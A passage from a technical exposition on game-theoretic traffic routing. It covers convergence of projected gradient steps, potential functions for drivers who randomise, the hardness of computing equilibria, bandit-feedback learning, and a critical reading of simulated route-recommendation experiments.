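The sum of this over the roads is a weighted average of total travel time and the Beckmann potential. It is convex under Harks's basic assumptions, so small fixed steps converge for any number of users. For two users on the two roads, the average has its minimum at 11/18, the equilibrium found earlier. Bhaskar and Lolakapuri say that efficient methods were known in 2018 only for identical users or straight-line costs, and that real applications rarely satisfy either condition.

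For users who differ, the curvature condition helps most when it holds with room to spare. With quartic BPR costs and two to four users, the inequality behind Harks's theorem gives more than monotonicity. It shows that the joint field is co-coercive with constant

(1 − 3/γ_n) / ((n + 16)a)

where a is the steepest slope of any road cost over the possible loads. By the convergence rule for co-coercive fields, projected steps on parallel roads converge from any start if αa is below 1/18 for two users, 1/38 for three and 1/100 for four. These limits are cautious, since near an equilibrium where both users use all the roads, two users can take steps six times as long. On longer paths the limits must be divided by the square of the largest factor by which a user's path-road matrix stretches a vector.

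The travel time on a BPR road has zero slope when the road is empty, so the field is not strongly monotone. Background traffic removes this problem too. If it always makes up at least a third of the flow on every road, the field is strongly monotone in road loads for any number of users, and the runs converge linearly. Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues (2017) prove in *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* that simultaneous projected steps also converge for strongly monotone fields when users share a linear limit, such as a cap on total traffic. A central operator adjusts a price for exceeding the limit, and users add this price to their gradients.

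Five users with quartic costs are exactly at the edge of the condition. The field is strictly monotone in road loads, so the equilibrium loads are unique, but it need not be co-coercive. A corrected version of Yang and colleagues' argument is useful here. It assumes strict monotonicity, step sizes with an infinite sum, and squared step sizes with a finite sum. Adding up the distance inequality over all steps shows that the sum of α_kF(P_k)·(P_k − P*) is finite. Since the α_k have an infinite sum, the inner product comes arbitrarily close to zero along some sequence of steps. By strict monotonicity, the road loads along this sequence approach the equilibrium loads. The shares come arbitrarily close to some equilibrium, and because the distance to that equilibrium converges, it converges to zero.

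The proof needs one further change for random updates. It can add up the users' squared distances, each divided by that user's probability of updating, instead of following each user separately. The probabilities then cancel in the expected change, which leaves the same inner product as for simultaneous updates. A standard theorem on random sequences of this kind gives convergence with probability 1 under the same three assumptions.

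If the field is monotone but not strictly monotone, the extragradient method still converges. The optimistic gradient method has a similar effect but needs only one new evaluation of the field per step. It moves by twice the current gradient step minus the previous one, and so uses the last change in the field to predict the next. Golowich and colleagues prove that in smooth monotone games, the total amount the players could save by deviating is of order 1/√T after T steps. Their proof covers players without constraints, and they leave projection onto a feasible set to future work.

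For larger groups of unequal users with quartic costs and little background traffic, the convergence guarantees are only local. If every road open to the users carries traffic at equilibrium, and each user supplies less than 4/9 of the traffic on every road, then the field is strongly monotone in road loads near that equilibrium, and small fixed steps converge from a close enough start. A run that starts further away may converge to another equilibrium or not converge at all.

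When each user is small, a planner can instead compute the user equilibrium, using plain path costs as the monotone field. Paccagnan and colleagues show that if costs depend smoothly on the average choice and individual choices stay within fixed bounds, no user at this equilibrium can gain more than an amount proportional to 1/M by changing paths alone, where M is the number of users. On the two roads with total demand fixed at 1, a user who deviates from the user equilibrium can save 2.6% of their own cost with two users, 0.5% with ten, and 0.05% with a hundred.

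## Drivers who draw one path at random

Drivers who each draw a single path at random have a common potential function whenever their weights are equal, whatever the shape of the road cost functions. In this they resemble negligible travellers more than users who split a demand across paths. Their potential is not convex, but small projected gradient steps still approach equilibria, though rarely one in which several drivers randomise.

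### Rosenthal's potential

The Beckmann potential measures the area under each road's cost curve. Rosenthal's potential, for a whole number of drivers, replaces the area with a sum. Let c_e(k) be the cost of road e when k drivers use it, and let ℓ_e be the number who do. Then

Φ = Σ_e [c_e(1) + c_e(2) + … + c_e(ℓ_e)]

When a driver switches roads, the sum for the old road loses its last term, which was the driver's cost there, and the sum for the new road gains a last term, which is the driver's cost there. A switch therefore changes Φ by exactly as much as it changes the driver's own cost. If drivers switch one at a time, and only when it lowers their own cost, Φ falls with every switch. There are finitely many path combinations, so the switching must end, and it can only end at a pure equilibrium.

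For the two drivers of weight 1/2, Φ is 2 + 3 = 5 if both take A, 2.75 + 3.25 = 6 if both take B, and 2 + 2.75 = 4.75 if they take different roads. A driver who leaves A when both are on it saves 0.25, and Φ falls from 5 to 4.75.

When drivers choose at random and independently, the potential becomes the expected value of this sum. If the two drivers take A with probabilities q_1 and q_2, then

Φ(q_1, q_2) = 6 − 1.25(q_1 + q_2) + 1.5q_1q_2

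The derivative with respect to q_1 is 1.5q_2 − 1.25, which equals driver 1's expected cost on A minus the expected cost on B.

Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis (2026), in *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback*, give a short proof that this works for any number of drivers. Take one road, let x_i be the probability that driver i uses it, and let K be the random number of other drivers there. Write V(ℓ) for the sum c(1) + … + c(ℓ). The road's expected contribution to Φ is

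x_i E[V(K + 1)] + (1 − x_i) E[V(K)]

Its derivative with respect to x_i is E[V(K + 1) − V(K)] = E[c(K + 1)], which is driver i's expected cost of using the road. Adding these derivatives along a path gives the expected path cost. So if all drivers take projected steps on their own expected costs at the same time, together they take one projected step on Φ.

Φ is linear in each driver's own shares, so it curves only because of products of different drivers' shares, such as the term 1.5q_1q_2. This term makes Φ curve upwards when both drivers move towards A together, and downwards when one moves towards A and the other towards B. The mixed equilibrium at q_1 = q_2 = 5/6, where Φ = 4.96, is therefore a saddle point. The minima are the two pure equilibria, where Φ = 4.75.

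### Why the two drivers end up on different roads

Let d_1 and d_2 be the two probabilities minus 5/6. As long as the projection doesn't clip a share, a projected step gives

- new d_1 = d_1 − 0.75αd_2
- new d_2 = d_2 − 0.75αd_1

Adding the two lines shows that each step multiplies d_1 + d_2 by 1 − 0.75α. Subtracting them shows that it multiplies the disagreement, d_1 − d_2, by 1 + 0.75α. This factor is above 1 for every positive α, so no step size makes the mixed equilibrium stable. A smaller step only slows the departure. With α = 0.4, a run that starts very close to the mixed equilibrium develops as follows:

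| Step | Driver 1's share on A | Driver 2's share on A | Most that either could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.840 | 0.830 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.852 | 0.815 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.902 | 0.764 | 0.079 |
| 14 | 1 | 0.636 | 0.159 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.336 | 0.084 |
| 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The driver who starts with the slightly higher share on A ends up there permanently. Even a difference of 10⁻¹² between the starting shares would grow to full size in about 100 steps.

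The run can still reach an unstable equilibrium from some starting shares. If the drivers start with exactly equal shares, their shares stay equal and converge to 5/6 for any α below 8/3. A long step can also make unequal shares equal. With α = 2 and starting shares of 0.1 and 0, the first step carries both shares past the edge of the simplex, and the projection returns both to 1. The shares then stay equal and converge to 5/6.

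The same instability occurs in networks with more than two roads. At a mixed equilibrium, the matrix of second derivatives of Φ, restricted to shifts among the paths each driver uses, has zeros on its diagonal because Φ is linear in each driver's own shares. Its eigenvalues therefore sum to zero. Unless the whole matrix is zero, it has a negative eigenvalue, and Φ falls along the corresponding eigenvector. Projected steps with α below 2/L never raise Φ, so a run that starts a little way along this eigenvector can't return to the equilibrium. The exceptions are equilibria where the randomising drivers don't affect one another. For example, if two identical roads each have one driver who always takes that road, and a third driver randomises between them, the steps leave the third driver's probabilities unchanged, whatever they are.

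Michou and colleagues cite similar results for other learning rules. Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos showed in 2009 that the continuous-time multiplicative update approaches equilibria that are pure for all but exceptional road costs. In 2021, Giannou and colleagues showed that a broad family of rules with noisy observations is stable at strict equilibria, where every driver has a single best path, but not at mixed ones.

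The instability develops slowly when there are many drivers. If n drivers of weight 1/n use the two roads, each step multiplies disagreements by 1 + 1.5α/n and the error in the expected flow by 1 − 1.5α(n − 1)/n. With 100 drivers and α = 2/3, one step removes 99% of the error in the expected flow, while disagreements grow by 1% per step and take about 70 steps to double. As with users who split a demand, the road flows settle long before the individual shares do. In a longer run, most drivers would each settle on one of the two roads.

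### How soon a run comes near an equilibrium

The earlier proof that small steps lower the Beckmann potential doesn't use convexity, so its first half also applies here. With α = 1/L, a step from p to z lowers Φ by at least (L/2)‖z − p‖². Let R be the most that Φ can fall in total. After T steps, the shortest step has a squared length of at most 2R/(LT). A short step implies a small gap, by the inequality that links the two, and the gap here is an upper bound on what any driver could save by changing probabilities. So in at least one of the first T profiles, no driver can save more than a constant times 1/√T.

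Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2022), in *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games*, prove that a run visits an ε-equilibrium, where no driver can save more than ε, within order 1/ε² steps. The result holds for any game with such a potential. The potential also keeps falling if drivers use different rules, for example if some take projected gradient steps and others use multiplicative updates. If drivers experience slightly different costs on the same road, the game may only be close to a potential game. The potential then falls until the run is within order √δ of an equilibrium, where δ measures how far the game is from a potential game.

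The guarantee covers the best profile of the run, which may not be the last. In the table above, the starting profile is already an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.01, but by step 14 a driver could save 0.159. The step lengths must shrink to zero, so all profiles after some step are close to equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't bound how many steps this takes.

The general formula for a safe step also gives a smaller step than necessary. Anagnostides and colleagues bound L by the largest absolute value of Φ times the total number of paths across all drivers. For the two drivers, this bound is 6 × 4 = 24, which gives α = 1/24, although the true L is 1.

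### Exact equilibria are hard to compute

The bound of order 1/ε² is useful for moderate accuracy, but each further correct digit multiplies it by 100. Researchers have therefore asked whether another method could find an exact equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the network and the number of drivers.

The difficulty of finding a pure equilibrium depends on whether all the drivers have the same endpoints. If they do, a standard flow algorithm finds one quickly. It replaces each road with copies that carry one driver each and have costs c(1), c(2) and so on, then finds the routes for all the drivers with the lowest total cost. In the two-road example, the copies of A have costs 2 and 3, and the copies of B have costs 2.75 and 3.25. The two lowest-cost copies are the first copy of A and the first copy of B, so the drivers take different roads.

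Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in 2004 that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete if the drivers have different endpoints. PLS is the class of problems of finding a local minimum among discrete options, where each improvement is easy to find but the chain of improvements may be exponentially long. A PLS-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, and nobody knows a fast method for solving one.

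Finding a mixed equilibrium is no harder than finding a pure one, because every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one. The problem belongs to PPAD as well as PLS. PPAD contains problems that ask for a fixed point of a continuous map. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020), by Fearnley and colleagues, showed that the problems in both PPAD and PLS are exactly those in the class CLS (continuous local search). Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, then proved that finding a mixed equilibrium is CLS-complete when drivers can choose among arbitrary sets of roads. In their proof, the problem is equivalent to finding, to exponential precision, a fixed point of gradient descent on a smooth function.

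Their construction does not produce sets of roads that form paths in a common network, so the routing case stayed open until September 2026. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan then proved in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* that finding an exact mixed equilibrium is CLS-complete, even if every road's cost is proportional to the number of drivers on it. Linear costs gave a convex potential when users split a demand, but they don't help here.

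The proof starts from the problem of finding a point in a box that a projected gradient step on a quadratic function leaves unchanged. This problem was already known to be CLS-complete. A quadratic function may contain squares such as x², but a potential that is linear in each driver's own shares can't. The proof therefore adds a copy y of x and replaces x² with xy. The two copies have to agree at every solution, but a positive product term pushes them apart, just as 1.5q_1q_2 pushes one driver to A and the other to B.

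Anagnostides and colleagues add control variables. If any control is strictly between 0 and 1, the copies agree and give a solution of the original problem. If all controls are 0 or 1, they encode a local minimum of a separate discrete search, which also gives a solution. The last step turns the resulting function into a road network.

The hardness results don't conflict with the bound of order 1/ε², because they concern finding exact or exponentially precise equilibria in the worst case. Ordinary projected steps can reach an ε of 1% or 0.1% of the travel time.

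The choice of update rule can matter even for moderate accuracy. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (2026) shows that rules based on the running total of all past costs can be exponentially slower than rules that start each step from the current shares, as projected gradient steps do. The paper links the difference to whether a rule forgets past costs. A path that was costly for a long time builds up a large total, and a rule based on that total won't use the path again until later costs offset it. Projecting only the running total, which fixed the time averages of large steps on two roads, therefore risks slow convergence in potential games.

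### A penalty on disagreement

Michou and colleagues prove that if all drivers have the same endpoints and each extra driver on a road raises its cost, exactly one mixed equilibrium gives all drivers the same probability of using each road. If everyone becomes more likely to use a road, its expected cost rises for everyone, so Φ curves upwards as long as all drivers use the same probabilities. A central program can find this equilibrium by storing one list of shares for all drivers and taking projected steps on it.

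Drivers who update separately need something else to keep them together, because any noise in their observations makes their shares differ. Michou and colleagues add a penalty to the potential:

Φ + (ρ/2) Σ_i ‖x_i − m‖²

Here x_i lists driver i's probabilities of using each road, m is the average of these lists over all drivers, and ρ is a positive number. In the update, each driver adds ρ(x_i − m) to the expected costs. The sum is higher than the expected cost for roads that the driver uses more than average, and lower for roads that the driver uses less than average.

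For the two drivers, the penalty leaves the factor for d_1 + d_2 at 1 − 0.75α and changes the factor for their disagreement to

1 − α(ρ − 0.75)

The disagreement shrinks if ρ is above 0.75 and α is below 2/(ρ − 0.75). With ρ = 1.5, both factors are 1 − 0.75α, so one step with α = 4/3 takes the drivers to the mixed equilibrium from any start, including a pure equilibrium.

The general theorem requires a sufficiently large ρ. Let δ_e and Δ_e be the smallest and largest amounts by which one more driver can raise the cost of road e. The condition is that, for every road,

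ρ > δ_e + (n/2)(Δ_e − δ_e)

The penalised potential is then strongly convex, so it has only one minimiser. Exchanging two drivers doesn't change the potential's value, so it can't change the minimiser either, and all drivers must have the same probabilities there. The penalty and its gradient are zero at such a point, so the minimiser satisfies the ordinary equilibrium condition. The penalty therefore selects an equilibrium of the original game without changing it, and using the penalty doesn't require knowing that equilibrium in advance.

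With linear costs, δ_e equals Δ_e, and ρ only has to exceed the steepest slope. In the example, one more driver adds 1 to the cost of A and 0.5 to the cost of B, so the theorem's condition is ρ > 1. The exact threshold of 0.75 is the average of the two slopes, because a driver's share on A can only rise if the share on B falls by the same amount.

The condition is much harder to meet when cost curves are steep. If ten drivers can use a road whose cost is k⁴ with k drivers, the second driver raises the cost by 15 and the tenth by 3,439, so the theorem requires ρ above 17,135. Such a large penalty raises L and requires shorter steps, while the guaranteed curvature still depends on the smallest increase, 15.

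The symmetric equilibrium may also be worse for every driver than a pure one. The penalty leads the two drivers to the mixed equilibrium, although both are better off in either pure one. With ten drivers, each driver's cost is 2.57 at the symmetric equilibrium. In a pure equilibrium, the cost is 2.4 for the seven drivers on A and 2.55 for the three on B. With 100 drivers, the difference nearly vanishes, with a cost of 2.507 at the symmetric equilibrium and 2.5 at a pure one.

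The proof requires all drivers to have the same endpoints. If two groups with different endpoints share some roads, a penalty within each group can keep its members alike, but Φ may still curve downwards when one group moves onto a shared road and the other moves off it.

### Estimating costs from the roads a driver used

All these updates use the expected cost of every path, but a commuter learns only about the roads they drove that day. Suppose the drivers repeat their trips for many rounds. In each round, every driver draws a path, observes some costs, and takes a projected step using estimates of the expected costs.

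Panageas, Skoulakis and colleagues (2023), in *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games*, study drivers who see the cost of each road they used. Their importance-weighted estimate for a road is

- the observed cost divided by the driver's probability of using the road, if the driver used it
- zero, if the driver did not

A driver who uses a road with probability x_e sees its cost in a fraction x_e of rounds. Dividing the observed cost by x_e makes up for the rounds in which the driver doesn't use the road, so the estimate is correct on average. The drivers' combined steps are therefore stochastic gradient descent on Φ, meaning gradient steps with random errors that average to zero.

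The errors can be very large. Suppose driver 1 takes B with probability 1/6 while driver 2 is on A, so that B costs 2.75. The estimate for B is 16.5 in one round out of six and zero otherwise. With α = 0.4, which is harmless when the costs are exact, the step after one trip on B would move a share of 3.3 to A, more than the driver has. At a probability of 0.01, the estimate would be 275 in one round out of a hundred. The average squared estimate is c²/x_e, which has no upper limit as x_e falls. If the probability reaches zero, the estimate is always zero, so it is no longer correct even on average.

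Drivers therefore have to keep trying every road. Panageas and colleagues project onto a smaller set, in which each useful road is chosen with probability at least μ. The average squared estimate is then at most c²/μ. This minimum makes drivers take some trips on roads they know to be bad, so μ has to shrink over time. As it shrinks, the estimates become noisier, so the steps have to shrink faster than μ, but not so fast that the algorithm stops making progress.

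The best compromise follows from their convergence bound. Let the step size at round t be proportional to t^(−a) and the floor to t^(−b). After T rounds, the remaining error has three parts:

- slow progress, of order T^(−(1−a)/2)
- noise, of order T^(−(a−b)/2)
- forced exploration, of order T^(−b)

Panageas and colleagues use a = 3/5 and b = 1/5, which makes the three exponents equal. The error then falls as T^(−1/5), up to a logarithmic factor, so reaching an accuracy of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁵ rounds.

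On a large network, a driver can't store a probability for every path. Panageas and colleagues instead store the probability of using each road, which is enough to calculate expected travel times. To draw a path, the program first converts these road probabilities into probabilities for a few paths. It finds the road with the smallest nonzero probability, picks a path through it, gives that path this probability, subtracts it from each road on the path, and repeats until nothing is left. On the two-stage trip with a probability of 3/4 for A in each stage, this gives 1/4 to BA, 1/4 to AB and 1/2 to AA. With m roads, the program never needs more than m + 1 paths. The drawback is that projection takes more work than sorting a short list, because the road probabilities must balance at every junction.

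### When drivers see only their total travel time

A driver with a watch but no record of each road learns only the total cost of the trip. Dadi, Panageas and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games*, extend the method to this case. If p is the drawn path, written as a list of zeros and ones for the roads, and M is the average of ppᵀ over the driver's lottery, the estimated list of road costs is

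(total cost) × M⁺p

where M⁺ is the pseudoinverse of M. On two parallel roads a path is a single road, and this reduces to the cost divided by the probability. On larger networks, the formula combines totals from overlapping paths to infer the costs of roads.

Exploration must now cover enough different combinations of roads, so Dadi and colleagues give some probability to each path in a small test set called a barycentric spanner. Every other path is a combination of the test paths with coefficients of limited size. On the two-stage trip, AA, AB and BA form such a set, because the cost of BB is the cost of AB plus the cost of BA minus the cost of AA. Step sizes and exploration shrink at the same rates as before. For networks without loops, Dadi and colleagues show how to find a test set and carry out each update in polynomial time.

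*Distributed Learning of Equilibria in a Routing Game*, by Barth, Cohen and colleagues, uses an older rule that avoids dividing by probabilities. A driver scales travel times to lie between 0 and 1 and defines the reward of a trip as 1 minus its travel time. After each trip, the driver moves the probabilities towards the path just used, by a small constant b times the reward. A rarely used path seldom triggers an update, so the estimates don't become extremely large. But the average change in a path's probability is proportional to that probability, as in a multiplicative update with small steps, and a driver who has dropped a path never tries it again. Barth and colleagues prove convergence for linear travel-time functions, but only for the continuous process that the rule approaches as b tends to zero.

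### Average rounds and the last round

Michou and colleagues combine cost estimates with the penalty. Their drivers know the total number of drivers, n, and see the cost of each road they used and how many drivers were on it. To apply the penalty, a driver needs the average probability m, which depends on everyone's private shares. But if ℓ drivers were on a road the driver used, ℓ − 1 others chose it. The driver divides ℓ − 1 by their own probability of using the road, or counts zero if they didn't use it. The result is an estimate of the sum of the others' probabilities that is correct on average. The drivers can therefore keep their probabilities close together without communicating.

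The penalised potential is strongly convex, so errors shrink faster than on a general potential, and the balance between noise and exploration changes. Michou and colleagues make the step size proportional to 1/t and the exploration weight proportional to t^(−1/3). The expected squared distance from the symmetric equilibrium is then of order t^(−2/3), and the most any driver could save is of order t^(−1/3).

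| | Panageas and colleagues | Dadi and colleagues | Michou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers observe | cost of each road used | total cost of the trip | cost and load of each road used |
| Endpoints | may differ | may differ | the same for all |
| Step size at round t | t^(−3/5) | t^(−3/5) | 1/t |
| Exploration at round t | t^(−1/5) | t^(−1/5) | t^(−1/3) |
| Rounds for accuracy ε | order 1/ε⁵ | order 1/ε⁵ | order 1/ε³ |
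| Guarantee covers | the average round | the average round | every round, including the last |

Improving the accuracy tenfold takes 100,000 times as many rounds under the first two guarantees and 1,000 times as many under the third. The third method does better partly because its conditions are easier, since its drivers see more and all make the same trip.

The first two guarantees bound the largest saving available to any driver, averaged over all rounds. If this average is small, most rounds are close to equilibrium, so a round picked at random probably is too, but the last round may not be. The drivers' probabilities averaged over time may also be far from equilibrium. Suppose the two drivers spend half the rounds with driver 1 on A and driver 2 on B, and the other half with these choices swapped. Every round is an equilibrium, but the averaged probabilities are 1/2 for both drivers,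 and at those probabilities each driver could save 0.25 by always taking A.

The number of rounds also depends on the number of drivers n and roads m. With step sizes tuned to the game, Panageas and colleagues give a bound of order n^6.5 m^7/ε⁵, which exceeds a billion for two drivers, two roads and ε = 0.1. For drivers who see only totals, the bound from Dadi and colleagues is n^13 m^13/ε⁵. Actual runs can be much faster. Panageas and colleagues tested their method on a chain of junctions, each joined to the next by two roads, with hundreds of thousands of possible paths. The largest available saving fell roughly like t^(−1/2) instead of t^(−1/5), and it was also small in the last round.

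The third method's t^(−1/3) rate can't be improved without changing its exploration schedule. Michou and colleagues give an example in which one road always costs at least 2 more than the other. Both drivers should avoid the more costly road completely, but under the schedule they still take it with a probability that falls only as t^(−1/3).

The methods also differ in what they guarantee a driver when the other drivers don't follow the same method. A common measure is regret, the driver's total cost minus the total cost of the best single path in hindsight. The first two methods keep regret to order T^(4/5) after T rounds, whatever the other drivers do, so the average regret per trip tends to zero.

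The penalty removes this protection. Suppose driver 2 always takes B. Driver 1's travel time is then 2 on A and 3.25 on B, so driver 1 should always take A. With ρ = 1.5, the penalised steps still lead driver 1 to take A only 5/6 of the time, and driver 1 keeps losing an average of 0.21 per trip. Michou and colleagues prove that the total loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They suggest that each driver track regret and permanently drop the penalty once the regret exceeds a threshold of order t^(2/3), the amount expected when everyone follows the method.

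## Route recommendations on two simulated networks

Yang and colleagues (2024) use simultaneous projected gradient steps in a simulated navigation system. Each user's app stores a list of path shares, presents them as probabilities and adjusts them as traffic changes. The users share the roads with drivers who have no app and choose their own routes.

### What each app observes

At every step, roadside computers report a number m for each road, its flow divided by its capacity. The app knows its own user's expected load x on the road, so it can subtract this load to find the flow from everyone else. It cannot tell other users from drivers without the app, but it doesn't need to. The user's own marginal cost on a BPR road with capacity k is

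t[1 + η(m^ζ + ζ(x/k)m^(ζ−1))]

which depends only on m and x. The app adds these costs along each path, takes a projected step and shows the user the new shares.

Suppose a road with a capacity of 60 is 90% full, and a user takes it with probability 0.4. With η = 0.35 and ζ = 1, the road's travel time is 1.315t, and the user's own effect adds only 0.0023t. With dozens of users, a user's own marginal cost is therefore almost the same as the travel time.

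In the parallel version of the system, all apps update at every step. In the random version, each app updates with probability 0.5 and otherwise keeps its current shares.

Drivers without the app follow a logit rule, which gives path s the probability

exp(−βC_s) / Σ_r exp(−βC_r)

where C_s is the path's initial travel time. If one path is a minute faster than another and β is 1 per minute, 73% of these drivers choose the faster path. In the apps' updates, these drivers are a fixed background flow. The paper gives no values for β or for the step size α.

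### Stable traffic

The first test network has nine junctions and linear cost functions, with η = 0.35 and a capacity of 60 on every road. Thirty users travel from junction 1 to junction 7, twenty from 3 to 9 and ten from 1 to 9, and each has three or four paths to choose from. Another fifty drivers do not use the app.

The second network has the layout of Sioux Falls, quartic BPR costs with η = 0.15, and a capacity of 100 on every road. Sixty app users travel from node 1 to node 10, twenty-five from 2 to 18, and fifteen from 4 to 16, with two or three paths each. Another 200 drivers travel without the app. The totals below include only the app users' expected travel times.

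| Advice | First network | Sioux Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path for everyone | 2264.8 | 3356.4 |
| A path drawn uniformly at random | 2076.7 | 3033.0 |
| Equilibrium that ignores other drivers | 2117.6 | 3300.3 |
| Equilibrium that includes other drivers | 2022.5 | 2571.7 |

Shortest-path advice performs worst because it sends all users with the same endpoints down one path. On the first network, it puts all 60 users on the road from 5 to 6. Equilibrium advice cuts users' total travel time by 11% on that network and by 23% on Sioux Falls.

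This baseline makes equilibrium advice look especially good, because a real navigation service would see the jam forming and send people elsewhere. An earlier test by Yang and colleagues (2023) shows how much the saving depends on the details of the baseline. With 20 users, they reported a total of 126 seconds with equilibrium advice, against 236 if everyone crowded onto the same roads. But half the users had two equally short paths on the empty network. If these users had all taken the other path, the total would have been about 140, and equilibrium advice would have saved 10% instead of 47%.

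Equilibrium advice improves on random advice by only 2.6% on the first network but by 15% on Sioux Falls, probably because quartic costs penalize overloaded roads much more heavily.

The shares on Sioux Falls settled after about 20 steps. The general convergence guarantee doesn't cover 100 users with quartic costs, so this result adds to the theory. The other drivers may have helped the shares settle if they supplied at least a third of the flow on every road, but the paper doesn't report road flows.

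If users with the same endpoints start with the same shares, parallel updates keep those shares identical, so the advice to all 100 users consists of only five independent numbers. Yang and colleagues report that the shares stopped changing but give no relative gap or other measure of how close they were to equilibrium. Without the step size, readers can't tell whether 20 steps is fast or slow.

### Accidents and updates

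In a second set of simulations, some roads become slower during the run. On the first network, an accident slows the road from 5 to 6 at step 150. On Sioux Falls, the road from 6 to 8 slows down at step 100 and the road from 10 to 16 at step 200. The table compares average travel times when users keep their original equilibrium advice and when all apps update in parallel.

| Network and trip | Users | Without updates | With updates |
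|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1 to 7 | 30 | 33.79 | 34.07 |
| First, 3 to 9 | 20 | 35.92 | 36.25 |
| First, 1 to 9 | 10 | 37.28 | 35.38 |
| **First, total** | 60 | 2104.8 | 2100.9 |
| Sioux Falls, 1 to 10 | 60 | 27.45 | 26.57 |
| Sioux Falls, 2 to 18 | 25 | 29.15 | 29.76 |
| Sioux Falls, 4 to 16 | 15 | 28.25 | 28.05 |
| **Sioux Falls, total** | 100 | 2799.7 | 2759.0 |

Updating reduces total travel time by 0.2% on the first network and 1.5% on Sioux Falls, so most of the system's advantage in these tests comes from the initial equilibrium advice.

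On the first network, ten users gain 1.90 each from the updates, while the other fifty lose about 0.3 each. Users travelling from 1 to 9 leave the damaged road and add traffic to roads the others use. Yang and colleagues call this the "paradox of route update". They argue it would rarely arise in practice, because users who knew about the accident would leave the damaged road anyway, so the others could not count on the lower travel times. That seems right, but it also means an operator can't promise every user a benefit from better information.

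Shortest-path advice gives totals of 2508.5 and 4265.2 in the accident scenarios. On the first network, travel times under this advice rise by 4.06 for each of the three groups. Evidently all 60 users stayed on the damaged road, so the baseline is shortest-path advice that is not updated after the accident.

Random updates end at almost the same totals, 2100.9 and 2759.2, but need more steps to settle. On Sioux Falls, the shares are stable again after step 300. With small steps, random updates should take about twice as long, since each app moves half as often. Yang and colleagues conclude that parallel updates are more effective.

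That conclusion may depend on the step size. Suppose 100 users each split a demand of 1/100 between the two roads of the running example, with α = 0.0165, a little above the exact limit of 0.0132 for parallel updates. Near equilibrium, a parallel step multiplies the error in road A's total load by −1.5, so the error grows. If each user instead updates with probability 0.5, the average multiplier is about −0.25 and the error shrinks quickly. Random updates can therefore settle at a step size where parallel updates oscillate. The paper doesn't vary the step size systematically, so its simulations can't show where one scheme starts to outperform the other.

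The paper describes these updates as advice to people who are already driving, but in the model every update covers complete paths from the original starting point, and no vehicle moves along a road. A driver who has already passed the last turn before an accident can't use the new shares, so actual savings from updates could be smaller.

### Expected flow and whole vehicles

The app presents its advice as a mixed strategy but calculates travel times at expected flows, so it computes a splittable Nash equilibrium. Drivers cannot split a vehicle across paths, so their actual travel times differ from the app's predictions.

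*Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2026) shows that, with straight-line costs, expected total travel time equals total travel time at the expected flows plus a variance term. On parallel roads, this term is the slope of each road's cost times the variance of its load, summed over the roads.

For two users of weight 1/2 each on the two roads, the app recommends A with probability 11/18 and predicts an average cost of 2.384. If the users draw their paths independently, the load on each road has a variance of 0.119. The slopes sum to 3, so the actual average cost is 2.384 + 3 × 0.119 = 2.741, which is 15% higher than predicted.

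The advice isn't an equilibrium for these drivers either. A user who takes A has an expected cost of 2.611, and one who takes B has an expected cost of 2.944, so always taking A would save 0.130 on average. The difference shrinks quickly as the number of equal users grows:

| Users | Advised probability of A | Predicted average cost | Actual average cost | Saving from always taking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
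| 2 | 0.611 | 2.384 | 2.741 | 0.130 |
| 10 | 0.712 | 2.457 | 2.518 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 0.746 | 2.495 | 2.501 | 0.004 |

On the first test network, the error is too small to change the ranking. If a user takes road e with probability p_e, drawing a whole path adds p_e(1 − p_e)t_eη/k to the user's expected cost on that road. Summed over all roads, the added cost is at most η/k = 0.35/60 times the user's expected free-flow travel time, which is less than 0.6% of the trip's cost. The total of 2022.5 could therefore rise by at most 12, while random advice is worse by 54.

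Quartic costs need a rougher estimate. If a road has an average load of M vehicles and all drivers draw their paths independently, the average congestion delay for a driver on the road exceeds the delay at the average load by a fraction of up to about 10/M. Of this, 4/M comes from counting the driver as a whole vehicle and 6/M from the variation in everyone else's choices. On Sioux Falls, this increases travel time by up to about 1.3% on a road at capacity and 3.5% on a road at twice capacity. Equilibrium advice should still beat random advice there, because their total travel times differ by much more than this.

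The simulated app receives the exact expected flow, but a real sensor counts vehicles, and those counts also vary randomly. Cominetti and colleagues present counts from a Dublin road, taken on Thursday mornings over two years, that roughly follow a Poisson distribution. A Poisson count with a mean of 100 vehicles has a standard deviation of 10. On a quartic road, a count 10% too high raises the calculated congestion delay by 46%, and a count 10% too low reduces it by 34%. With a fixed step size, this noise would keep the shares fluctuating.

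### When the traffic data are wrong

An app with wrong data computes the equilibrium of a different game. For example, one version of the system ignores drivers without the app. This error raises the users' total cost by 4.7% on the first network, enough to make the advice worse than choosing routes at random. On Sioux Falls, where costs rise much more steeply with traffic, it raises the total by 28%.

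Some users can still benefit when the app ignores other drivers. On Sioux Falls, users travelling from node 4 to node 16 have an average travel time of 22.39 in that case, compared with 22.64 when the app includes other drivers. Yang and colleagues call this the "paradox of misinformation" and argue that it would not last, because other users would see the true travel times and stop following the advice.

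When the app ignores other drivers on Sioux Falls, the users' total falls from 3300.3 to 2762.3 in the accident scenario, even though two roads become slower. The paper doesn't discuss this result. Perhaps the slowdown pushed users off roads that the app had wrongly judged to be nearly empty. With correct data the total is almost the same, 2759.0, so this scenario alone would suggest that ignoring other drivers hardly matters.

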